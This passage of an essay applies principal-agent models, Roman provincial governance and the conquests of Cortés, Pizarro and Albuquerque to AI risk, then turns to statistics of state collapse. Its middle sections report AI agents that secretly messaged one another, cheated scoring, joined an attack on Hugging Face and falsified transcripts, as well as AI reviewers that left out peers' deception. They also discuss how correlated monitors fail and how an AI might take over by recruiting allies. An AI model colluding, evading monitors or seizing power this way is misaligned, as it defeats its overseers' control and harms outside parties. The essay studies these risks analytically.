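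Verres's alleged plan to bribe his jurors fits the model too. Suppose a governor who has stolen 10 spends 4 on bribes and cuts his chance of punishment from 30% to 10%. He keeps 6 and faces an expected loss of 4, so the bribes make a previously unprofitable theft profitable. Larger thefts are especially hard to deter when bribery is possible because they pay for larger bribes.

| Remedy | What it was meant to change | How it failed |
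|---|---|---|
| Extortion court | Raise the chance of punishment | Jurors shared the interests of the accused or took bribes |
| One-year terms | Limit the gain and bring a trial sooner | The Senate granted extensions |
| Salaries and careers | Raise the loss from punishment | The throne was worth more than any career |
| Equestrian prefect in Egypt | Lower the gain from rebellion | The prefect could support somebody else |
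| Separate civil and military posts | Make rebellion harder | Generals still had armies |

The model assumes that the principal can impose the penalty. Suppose an agent will lose 40 if he submits to punishment. If he revolts, he has an even chance of success and will lose 60 if he fails. His expected loss from revolt is only 30, so he revolts, though he would have submitted to a punishment of 25. A heavier penalty deters an agent who cannot fight back, but it can provoke a revolt if the agent has the means to resist, as may have happened with Caesar.

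### What would an AI system have to lose?

An AI system has no salary to lose or villa to buy, so each quantity in the model needs another meaning. The gain could be whatever its training has led it to pursue, such as a high score on a task, or the computing power and access that would help it get one. LaCroix argues that an AI agent, unlike a human one, has no inherent values that could conflict with its principal's, because people program its objectives. This gives developers an advantage emperors lacked, since they can try to change what the agent wants instead of only threatening it. But people cannot specify an objective completely, as LaCroix accepts, and a system may not learn the one they intended.

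An AI system's potential loss is harder to define. Developers can shut a system down, retrain it or take away its access, but the prospect of these measures deters it only if its aims depend on avoiding them. A system whose only aim is to complete its current task has nothing to lose once the task is over. If a system's aims extend to what later copies will do, the loss could be very large, because developers who catch one copy can retrain or withdraw all of them.

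In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible as set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. They worked together on ways to cheat the scoring, and about 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Some agents risked ruining their own task to gather information for the others. Organisers looked for volunteers among agents that had little of their run left, and so had little to lose, but at least one agent with a large remaining budget also agreed after others pressed it. The incident is some evidence that penalising a single agent would not do much to deter behaviour like this.

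Developers can record an AI system's actions far more completely than Rome could record a governor's, which should raise the chance of punishment. But the records are useful only if they are accurate, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it identified were small tests that were easy to spot.

### The dispute over applying the model to AI

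In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used research on principals and agents to criticise a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems pursue imperfect measures of what people want, some of them seek influence, and people gradually lose control of the future. Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency losses, the losses a principal suffers when an agent does not serve him faithfully. He replied that economists had not found that smarter agents serve their principals worse. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are usually modest.

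Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers. He doubted that the king would be worse off, on average, with more capable ones. Christiano answered that the king would be worse off once a neighbouring king had cleverer advisers too. To keep up, he would increasingly have to defer to his own advisers on matters he understood less and less. Both could be right, because Hanson's point is about hiring one better agent, while Christiano's is about competition that removes the choice of whether to rely on agents.

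Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed principal-agent research in 2020 and concluded that it offers little evidence either way about AI risk. They searched widely and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an unforeseen catastrophe is. Small changes in the assumptions can also change the results greatly. Hanson argued that ordinary employers face unforeseen actions too, and that anyone who expects AI to be different should build a model that shows why. His request is reasonable, but Carlier and Davidson doubted that such a model would teach us much, because its result would follow almost directly from its assumptions about the principal's ignorance.

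Carlier and Davidson also argued that Christiano's scenario does not require unusually large agency losses. AI systems could earn ordinary gains from ordinary work and later use them to take control. Caesar's career followed this pattern. His command gave the Senate a conquered Gaul, and his personal profits from the war might have been tolerable on their own. The disaster came when he later used the money and the army against the state. A model that measured only how well he governed would not have accounted for it.

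The disagreement is partly about whether the principal can take the task back. A principal who can always refuse to delegate, or dismiss the agent, can limit his losses. Carlier and Davidson suggested that people would soon stop using AI systems if they could not hold the systems to their agreements. The Senate discovered that it could not enforce its orders on Caesar only when it tried. People who use AI may get earlier warnings, since they will rely on many systems and see some of them fail in minor ways first.

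### How much alignment does delegation require?

Principals are often right to employ agents who do not fully share their aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clients who use a financial adviser despite disliking the fees. The paper compares three properties of an agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it.

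In one example, the principal thinks that two states of the world are equally likely. She must bet on one of them, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so either bet is worth 0 to her on average. An agent that shares her values is 80% confident of the first state when that state is real, and 90% confident of the second when that one is. It therefore always picks the winning bet, so delegating to it is worth 1.

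Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing over every possible decision is rational only if the principal, on learning what the agent believes and wants, would come to agree with its preferences. This amounts to near-perfect alignment. Delegating one kind of decision can make sense with much less alignment, provided that the agent's better information or wider reach outweighs the difference in values.

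Reach can also count against an agent, because an agent with more options may face, or create, situations that the principal would have avoided. Caesar was given the limited task of defending a frontier, but his army and freedom of action let him turn it into a war of conquest and later a civil war. The mathematics assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences, which real people and AI systems often lack. It also requires the principal to estimate what the agent might do with its reach, and the Senate misjudged this with Caesar.

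### Rulers who replace their officials

AI might let a ruler do without human governors. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) examines this possibility for modern dictators, who have usually had to choose between capable subordinates and loyal ones. A capable general wins wars but is well placed to stage a coup. Gunitsky's summary of the article, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), describes two ways out of this trade-off: AI can watch officials more closely, or it can do their jobs.

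Better detection does not make punishment much more likely if the people who must act on it are reluctant to do so. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The senators on the extortion court's juries also had reasons to protect their peers.

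Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, makes the related point that a repressive regime that sees everything still needs people to enforce its will, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, worries instead that AI surveillance could help autocrats root out officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate, as officials who protected democracies have often done. Lian's point is strongest while people still carry out the orders, but Nagawa's concern would grow if monitoring became good enough to deter even justified disobedience.

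Replacing officials with AI systems would remove one source of disobedience, but Gunitsky and Schneier expect the ruler to become dependent on the engineers who build and maintain the systems, whom they call "digital praetorians". These engineers could delay a warning or change which threats the ruler sees, and he would not understand their work well enough to notice. Many autocracies will also have to rent their systems from foreign companies. Gunitsky points out that a United States export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of that month.

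This argument assumes that AI systems will keep needing engineers. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects the systems to run themselves soon. If that happened, the ruler would depend on the systems instead of the engineers, and their obedience would matter even more. The history of the governors fits the argument's more general point, since Diocletian reduced the danger from governors but still had to worry about generals.

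### Can AI agents check one another?

Many of Rome's remedies relied on officials to report or restrain each other. This worked in Britain under Nero because the procurator and the governor had separate careers and no reason to protect each other, but it worked badly in the extortion court when the jurors had the same interests as the accused. Developers use a similar method when they have one AI system monitor another.

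The agents in the OpenAI incident behaved more like the jurors. METR found that over 90% of the agents already active on the shared message board quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face, although many recognised that it was outside their task. Between three and six considered alerting people to what other agents were doing, but none did. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. The agents occasionally restrained each other. One asked the group whether it should email a real researcher to get access to data and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering, although both had been using a system without permission.

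The incident does not show that AI monitors always fail, because nobody had given these agents the job of reporting on each other. About 95% of them were copies of one experimental model, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. They were more like a governor's own staff, whose behavior would have taught Rome little about procurators.

METR's experience with its own AI reviewers is a closer test, because their job was to check. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. These reviewers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining, and one left out that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no case of a reviewer lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

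In the earlier example, where cheating gains the agent 10 and punishment takes away 40, the agent stays honest only if the chance of punishment is at least 25%. Suppose each monitor has a 15% chance of catching the agent, and being caught always leads to punishment. Two monitors that make unrelated mistakes catch it about 28% of the time, which is enough. Two copies with identical blind spots still catch it only 15% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't help. Using models from different developers should help, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. People should also review a sample of the cases that the AI monitors have passed.

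## Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque as precedents for AI takeover

An AI system that sought power might start with little more than the computers it ran on. People who began with almost nothing would be a closer comparison than Rome's governors and generals, who already had provinces and legions when they turned on the capital. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three European commanders of the early 1500s who defeated much larger powers with at most about a thousand of their own men.

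Kokotajlo was answering a view he attributed to the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, that taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined. On that view, an AI system would have to start with the resources of a major country or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Kokotajlo thought this view made people too confident. He later pointed to a report by Joe Carlsmith, which put the chance of a takeover at only 40% even if AI systems had already escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage.

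### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, against the orders of the governor of Cuba. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented the Aztecs, then entered their island capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Montezuma hostage. The governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. The rest recovered in Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long fought the Aztecs, and returned the next year to besiege and capture the city.

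Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532, just after a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him, and Pizarro's men ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and captured him. They gave orders through Atahualpa for months, killed him, and then ruled through other Inca nobles. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco.

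Afonso de Albuquerque wanted to control the trade of the Indian Ocean for Portugal by seizing its main ports. Kokotajlo gives these figures for the three men:

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European soldiers | About 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 at the final siege | Inca generals and nobles | Parties to local conflicts |
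| Opponents | 80,000–300,000 warriors | An empire much larger than the Aztec one | Richer states, some with more cannons |
| Epidemic | Smallpox from 1520 | Before he arrived | None that helped him |

The dates given for Albuquerque overstate his success. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but he failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Without Aden, the Portuguese could never fully close the Red Sea route to their competitors.

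### Modest advantages

Kokotajlo does not think that technology alone explains these victories. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Americas, but armoured men still died in battle, and a gun of the time took about two minutes to reload. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and sailing home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better than Cortés did.

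He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century building forts and seizing ports around Africa. They knew how to find a ruler's enemies and use them. The Europeans were divided too. Cortés had to fight the men sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side later fought a civil war, but no local ruler managed to exploit those divisions in the same way.

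In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey him by looking like a better choice than his rivals and by defeating those rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so he never has to be stronger than everybody at once. An AI system could do the same with somewhat better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda. The war might be fought between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

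The size of the technological advantage is disputed. One reader quoted a military historian who thought Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology, though often not in other technology. He thought horses, steel or tightly disciplined infantry would each probably have been enough to win, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages. If he is right, the American conquests are weak evidence of what a *modest* advantage can do. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor but still doubted that 500 locals with the same equipment would have succeeded. He also noted that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

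### Who conquered Mexico?

Spaniards were a tiny part of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, refuge and knowledge of the country. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 Tlaxcalans joined about 500 Spaniards in 1519. Noticonquista (2021), a history project at Mexico's national university, estimates that the army in the final campaign had 200,000 to 300,000 fighters, about 1,000 of them Spanish.

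These totals depend on Spanish chroniclers' rough numbers. A second article from Oxford University Press puts the Spanish share at less than 1%, which would be right if the army exceeded 100,000. The share would be slightly above 1% with 80,000 allies, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. The allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards on all of these estimates.

The historian Matthew Restall goes further and argues that Cortés was not really in charge. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's 2019 review of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, the book argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city that had recently left their alliance for the Aztecs. It also claims that Montezuma was never a prisoner, but kept the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities. Restall sees the final siege as a war among the region's noble factions, in which leading families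 of Texcoco, formerly an Aztec partner, changed sides. He also calls Cortés a mediocrity whose later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly.

Other specialists accept only part of this. Grunberg (2022), reviewing the Spanish edition, *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, agrees that smallpox and native allies were very important. But he says many witnesses confirm Montezuma's captivity, and no source describes the war as a contest between a Tlaxcalan alliance and an Aztec one. In his view, Cortés consulted his captains but made the final decisions, and quickly saw that he could exploit resentment of Aztec rule. Huber and Schwaller (2025), in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma*, object that Restall's name for the conflict, the "Spanish-Aztec War", leaves out the Tlaxcalans. They also warn that the surviving native texts date from after the conquest, when their authors had reasons to please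 the new rulers.

A very large coalition defeated the Aztec empire, and a few hundred Spaniards ended up dominating that coalition. Whoever is right about Cortés's leadership, it is therefore misleading to say that a few hundred men defeated an empire. This fits Kokotajlo's account of takeover as diplomacy quite well, but it weakens the contrast with the view he was arguing against, because by the final siege the coalition may well have been stronger than the forces it faced.

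According to Carballo, states in the region usually taxed those they defeated and otherwise left them alone, so to the Tlaxcalans, helping the Spanish looked like a way to replace one distant overlord or weaken a rival. The Spanish wanted direct control, but their control of the region was still far from complete in 1525, and the Tlaxcalans kept some self-government through the sixteenth century. The takeover therefore continued long after the battle that people remember, and the allies had some time to bargain.

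### Would they have won without disease?

In the discussion of the AI Impacts essay, Matthew Barnett, who later argued against most uses of analogy in debates about AI, objected that disease had defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. Peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other infections that Europeans had lived with for centuries. If epidemics were the main cause of the conquests, the lesson for AI would be about engineered pandemics, and the conquerors' skill would hardly matter.

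The often-quoted death toll of 90 to 95% refers to the native population of the Americas as a whole, over many decades and several epidemics. Estimates for the smallpox epidemic of 1520 in central Mexico generally run from a quarter to a half of the population. Barnett cited about 40%. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found. Nobody has a reliable count of how many other people the epidemic killed.

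Kokotajlo replied that even the death of 90% of the population would not explain the result. A force that conquered a region with 10,000 times its own numbers, after disease had killed nine in ten people there, would still have beaten a population 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that when nine in ten people die, a society's power falls by far more than a factor of ten, because nobody is left to give orders, bring in the harvest or care for the sick. Barnett's argument about organised power is the stronger one, although neither the Aztecs nor their allies had lost close to 90% of their people by 1521.

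Kokotajlo's better reply was that smallpox spread through Tenochtitlan only after the Spaniards had fled it, and that it also killed people in Tlaxcala, including some of its leaders. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down what he expected to find before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of the conquests, and scored himself afterwards. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. One reader noted that the scoring rules were vague, and another that Prescott was badly out of date. The estimate also relies on Cortés having effectively ruled Mexico through Montezuma before the epidemic, which Restall denies.

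The peoples around the Indian Ocean already had the same diseases as Europeans, so Albuquerque's victories at Goa and Malacca show that a small force could defeat a much larger one without help from an epidemic. Barnett objected that Albuquerque took ports and left the great inland empires alone. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca was itself a state, with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had.

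Both points are fair, but they leave the American cases unsettled. Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires with the help of epidemics, while Albuquerque captured ports without such help. This is what we would expect if disease mattered a great deal, but Albuquerque also had a different aim, to which his advantage was unusually well suited. Portuguese warships could beat almost any others in those waters, and he could choose where to land, but he could not have relied on the ships to take an inland city such as Delhi.

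### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked his cases to suit his conclusion. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that the same period would contain a third such story, and found Albuquerque in about 20 minutes. The prediction was a real test, but an easy one, because a search for successful conquerors will turn up successful conquerors. He also wrote that the conquistadors had not had "many failed attempts and a few successes". There were quite a few failures:

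| Expedition | Approximate size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | 110 | Maya warriors killed about half, and he died of his wounds |
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | 200 | Local warriors drove the party off and fatally wounded him |
| Ayllón, south-eastern coast of North America, 1526 | 600 | The colony failed within months, and about 150 people returned |
| Narváez, Florida, 1527–1536 | 600 | Only four of the men who went inland reached Mexico City |
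| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–1543 | 600 | He died of fever, and about half his men survived |
| Coutinho and Albuquerque, Calicut, 1510 | Over 1,000 | The defenders killed Coutinho and wounded Albuquerque |
| Albuquerque, Aden, 1513 | Over 1,000 | The assault on the walls failed |

Before Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition to Florida failed, the governor of Cuba had sent him to arrest Cortés, whose smaller Spanish force defeated him.

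The conquests of Mexico and Peru prove that a few hundred outsiders can end up ruling an empire of millions, and more failures like Narváez's would not change that. But every failure counts against the claim that such attempts usually succeed. In answer to a question about failed conquistadors after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that there had been half a dozen to a dozen such parties in the Americas. Counting those alongside Cortés and Pizarro gives a success rate between one in four (2 of 8) and one in seven (2 of 14).

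Kokotajlo could fairly reply that most of these parties starved in places with no empire to capture. Counting only attacks on organised states, and each of Albuquerque's targets separately, gives five successes (Mexico, Peru, Goa, Malacca and Hormuz) and two failures (Calicut and Aden), a success rate of 71%. Neither list is complete, and the second leaves out Portuguese defeats by Chinese fleets in the early 1520s. The rate depends so heavily on what counts as an attempt that applying any of these numbers to AI would be unwise.

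A low success rate would not be very reassuring if there were many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt by an AI system has a 5% chance of success. The chance that twenty independent attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. But people who survived the first attempt would presumably improve their defences, so later attempts would not be independent. The outcome would depend on how much people learned and how fast they acted on it.

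The Spanish began trying to conquer Yucatán in 1527, but the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Maya had many small states and no emperor whom the Spanish could seize and rule through. This suggests that a region with no central authority is hard to take over quickly, even though its divisions help an invader find allies. The modern world has no single ruler either, though a few companies and data centres may be more central to it than any government.

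### Allies, experience and support from home

The Spanish found allies because the Aztecs already had enemies. Rival governments, companies and political movements might likewise accept an AI system's help against each other, even if they distrusted it. An AI adviser that helps one side win is therefore a closer counterpart to Cortés than an army of robots. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* adds that competition could make such an alliance more likely. Cortés acted before Spain grew stronger in the Americas because another Spaniard might have got there first. An AI system that feared a rival might also act too early, while it still needed human helpers and people could still defeat it.

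The comparison is weaker on experience. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before leaving for Peru, while the Incas apparently knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. No AI system has conquered a country, and Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might make up for this. The conquests don't support that assumption, since he attributes the conquistadors' skill to practice. People today are also better informed than Atahualpa was. They have read about Cortés, argued about AI takeover for years and seen AI agents break into a real company during a test.

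Kokotajlo also considered a case in which the weaker side kept its independence. In the 1850s the United States, which had far better military technology, sent warships to force Japan to open its ports. Japan made concessions but stayed independent and modernised. Its government had followed foreign affairs through Dutch traders, who warned it that the ships were coming. Before checking, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that Japan's ruler had stayed well away from the American visitors. He accepts that Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more than Japan's knowledge of the outside world. Even so, Japan is some evidence that a weaker party can do much better if it knows what to expect.

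Support from home has a less clear parallel in AI. Kokotajlo stresses that Spain and Portugal never committed close to their full strength, and that Cortés and Pizarro won largely without their help. Yet Cortés doubled his force with men sent from Cuba, Albuquerque received regular reinforcements, and all three gained respect by claiming to speak for a powerful king. After 1521, ships kept bringing settlers and officials, which helped Spain dominate the allies who had won the war. An AI system that had escaped its developer would have no such backing. It might be able to add copies of itself faster than any fleet could bring reinforcements, but only if it could get enough computing power without the hardware's owners noticing.

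One reader asked why small, capable groups do not take over countries all the time if modest advantages are enough. He suggested that powerful states would punish them and that conquest now brings little profit. Both factors would also restrain a small company or army that used AI, though the threat of punishment might not deter an AI system acting for itself.

### What the conquests refute

The conquests of Cortés and Pizarro show that a would-be ruler need not begin with more power than everyone else combined. Each man began with a tiny share of the resources in the region he came to dominate, and gained the rest by recruiting local people. Anyone who rules out an AI takeover because an AI system would start small has to explain why it could not recruit in the same way. A lack of miraculous weapons would not rule out a takeover either, but because the importance of steel and horses is disputed,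 it is unclear how small a technological advantage could be enough.

The conquests do not refute a more careful version of the view Kokotajlo attacked, which says that the winning *coalition* must be stronger than its opponents by the end. In that version, the danger depends on whether people would join such a coalition and whether they could leave once they saw where it was heading. The conquests were also regional. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so even as existence proofs they show something smaller than the global takeover people fear from AI.

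Like the Roman cases, these conquests cannot show whether AI systems will want power. Kokotajlo wrote at the outset that his cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. After reading three histories, he withdrew a caveat that had limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". Perhaps he should have kept it, because he had no case of a small force taking an inland empire that had neither an epidemic nor a civil war.

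## Counting many collapses instead of choosing one

Estimates of the conquistadors' success rate ranged from about 14% to 71%, depending on what counted as an attempt. Researchers who build datasets try to avoid this problem by writing down their rules before they count. The rules set out which cases to include, what counts as the end of each one and, ideally, how to classify the causes. Researchers can then estimate how the risk of ending changes over time. Using rules is much better than choosing a single example, because it brings in dull cases as well as dramatic ones. But the result still depends heavily on the rules, and people who see only the headline figure don't know what the rules were.

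### What counts as a state, and as its end

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, compiled *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), which lists more than 440 states from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources from the people of a territory by force and impose rules on them. He left out city-states, as well as 30 other societies because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. The 30 include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), whose collapses are among the most famous.

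The list uses end dates that historians commonly accept. These may mark the breakdown of a state's government and economy, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or a republic becoming an empire, as Rome did. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Kemp developed the list, also describes a stricter version that counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. CSER warns users not to assume that every ending was a collapse. As of 2024, Kemp had not yet coded why each state ended.

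The choice of unit can greatly change the apparent risk. A historian who divides 2,000 years of Chinese rule into ten dynasties will record ten endings, or one every 200 years. Another historian could agree on every event but treat the period as one continuous state, and would then record one ending at most.

### How risk changes with age

A hazard rate is the chance that something ends during a period, given that it lasted until the period began. The figures below are for 100 invented states.

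| Century of the state's life | States at the start | States that end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Second | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| Third | 63 | 25 | 40% |
| Fourth | 38 | 15 | 39% |

Fewer states end in the fourth century than in the second, but only because fewer are left. Each surviving state is more likely to end than it was in the second century.

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) estimated how a premodern state's risk of ending changed with its age. They used 324 states from MOROS, dating from 2000 BC to AD 1800, and 291 from Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists compile. In both sets, the risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries after a state formed, then levelled off. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, according to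 the University of Exeter, where one of the researchers works. Because the risk to states stopped rising, a few of them lasted much longer than usual.

The researchers checked whether their choices of states and dates had produced the pattern. Members of the team explain in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which often end in family disputes over the succession. They also used early and late estimates for when each state began and ended. The Byzantine Empire, for example, could be said to have ended in 1453, in 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople, or in the seventh century, when it lost most of its territory.

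News coverage focused on a different number. Wageningen University's magazine ran the headline *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), but an average lifespan doesn't show whether states become more likely to end as they age. If every state had a constant 0.5% chance of ending each year, states would also last 200 years on average, and a 200-year-old state would be in no more danger than a new one. The figure is also not a deadline, because the risk does not jump when a state turns 200.

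### Do states age at all?

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found no sign that the 168 empires it studied became more likely to collapse as they got older. They lasted 298 years on average, and half of them lasted more than 210. These figures are almost exactly what we would expect if an empire had a constant risk of collapse, about a third of one percent a year. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of about 40 ancient empires reached the same conclusion.

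Ciliberti tested the data against the constant-risk curve and found no significant difference. As Ciliberti acknowledges, this does not prove that the risk was constant. The test was also somewhat lenient, because Ciliberti drew the curve using the average of the same 168 empires, which makes a good fit easier to get.

The two studies may disagree because they used different lists. Ciliberti's source treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. It also includes empires that lasted only a few years, such as the Third Reich. MOROS includes only states whose institutions can work without a charismatic ruler. This definition is sensible, but it excludes realms that fell apart when their conqueror died, which removes short-lived states from the list.

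Short-lived states also leave fewer records, which could make risk appear to rise with age when it does not. Suppose that 40% of surviving states end each century, whatever their age. Of 100 new states, 40 end in the first century, but 30 of those leave too little evidence to be listed. The list therefore contains 70 states, and 10 of them (14%) end in their first century. Of the remaining 60, 24 (40%) end in their second. A researcher using this list would conclude that states become more fragile as they age.

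Nobody knows how many states are missing in this way. Scheffer and colleagues found the same pattern in two databases, which makes coding errors a less likely explanation but does less to rule out bias from lost records, since both databases depend on what survived. The way societies recover from shocks would be better evidence. Many systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Researchers have found signs of this in the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American South-west, which both recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before their populations collapsed. This supports the idea of ageing without relying on a list of start and end dates. But the examples are not irrefutable, according to the Wageningen magazine Resource, and Scheffer told the magazine that such data do not exist for most premodern states.

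### Kemp's larger argument

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) uses this research to explain why societies fail. The publisher's description on NetGalley contrasts the book's more than 440 lifespans with the few cases in Jared Diamond's *Collapse*. According to a sympathetic summary, *The People's History of Collapse*, Kemp argues that inequality makes societies fragile and that democratic participation makes them more resilient. Historians have mostly had to rely on records left by elites, who had the most to lose when a state fell. Kemp thinks many premodern states were so predatory that their end was not necessarily bad for ordinary people. But Ward-Perkins's evidence that living standards fell in the Roman West is a reason to check this case by case.

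Reviewers have remarked on the book's broad scope. Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), calls it an "all-encompassing grand narrative" and mentions that Kemp himself acknowledges that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. The Dublin Review of Books' *Messy versus Tidy* (2026) discusses it alongside Johan Norberg's *Peak Human*, a book about golden ages, as another attempt to explain the fortunes of nations and empires.

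The claim about causes is the most open to dispute. In 2024, MOROS had no coded data on causes, so its hundreds of lifespans could not be used to show that inequality shortened any of them. That part of the argument has to come from case studies and theory, as it does in books with fewer cases. Scheffer, Kemp's co-author, told Resource that the chances of survival differed very little between forms of government. That seems to conflict with the claim about democratic participation but tests it only weakly, because few states before 1800 let many of their people participate.

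### Lists that contain only failures

Leaving surviving states off a list makes the risk look higher than it was. Suppose three states lasted 100, 200 and 300 years, and a fourth has lasted 400 years and still exists. That is three endings in 1,000 years of rule, or 0.3% a year. Without the survivor, it is three in 600 years, or 0.5% a year. This mistake is called selection on the outcome. Miller's list of treacherous guards has the same fault, and sophisticated mathematics can have it too.

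Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted a single curve to 14 empires, including the Mongol, British and Napoleonic ones. They explain decline by a growing burden of administration and coordination, much as Tainter does. In their equation, an empire's size *x* changes over time *t* as

d*x*/d*t* = *r* *x* (1 − e^(*αt*)),

where *r* is the rate of expansion and *α* is how fast the burden grows. The empire expands while *t* is negative, reaches its peak when *t* is 0, and shrinks from then on. The burden depends only on the passage of time, so if *α* is positive, every empire in the model has to decline, even if it stops expanding or reforms its government.

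The curve fits the 14 empires well, but all of them had risen and fallen before anyone chose them, so the fit shows only that the curve can describe empires that declined, not that empires have to decline. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some abrupt losses of territory that they thought were probably quirks of record-keeping, such as Portugal's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822. That loss was real and quick, because Brazil declared independence from Portugal in 1822. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries usually stayed near their largest size until they ended, so a smooth decline would describe them poorly.

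### Missing records and moralising gods

In 2019 researchers using Seshat reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods, who punish people for wrongdoing, appeared only after societies had become large and complex. This contradicted a popular theory that such beliefs had helped societies to grow. The researchers had coded 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years, so the finding seemed much better supported than one based on a historian's favourite example.

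Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 61% of the entries on moralizing gods were blank. Most of the blanks came from societies of fewer than a million people, and the original team had counted every blank as evidence that a society had no such gods. When Beheim and colleagues used only the entries that had data, or filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, they found the reverse of the original order, with the gods coming before the growth in complexity.

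Small societies often had no writing, so nobody recorded what they believed. If a researcher treats missing records as evidence of disbelief, belief in moralising gods will seem to begin at about the same time as writing, which tends to appear when a society is already large. Adding more societies of the same kind would not help, because their records would be missing for the same reason.

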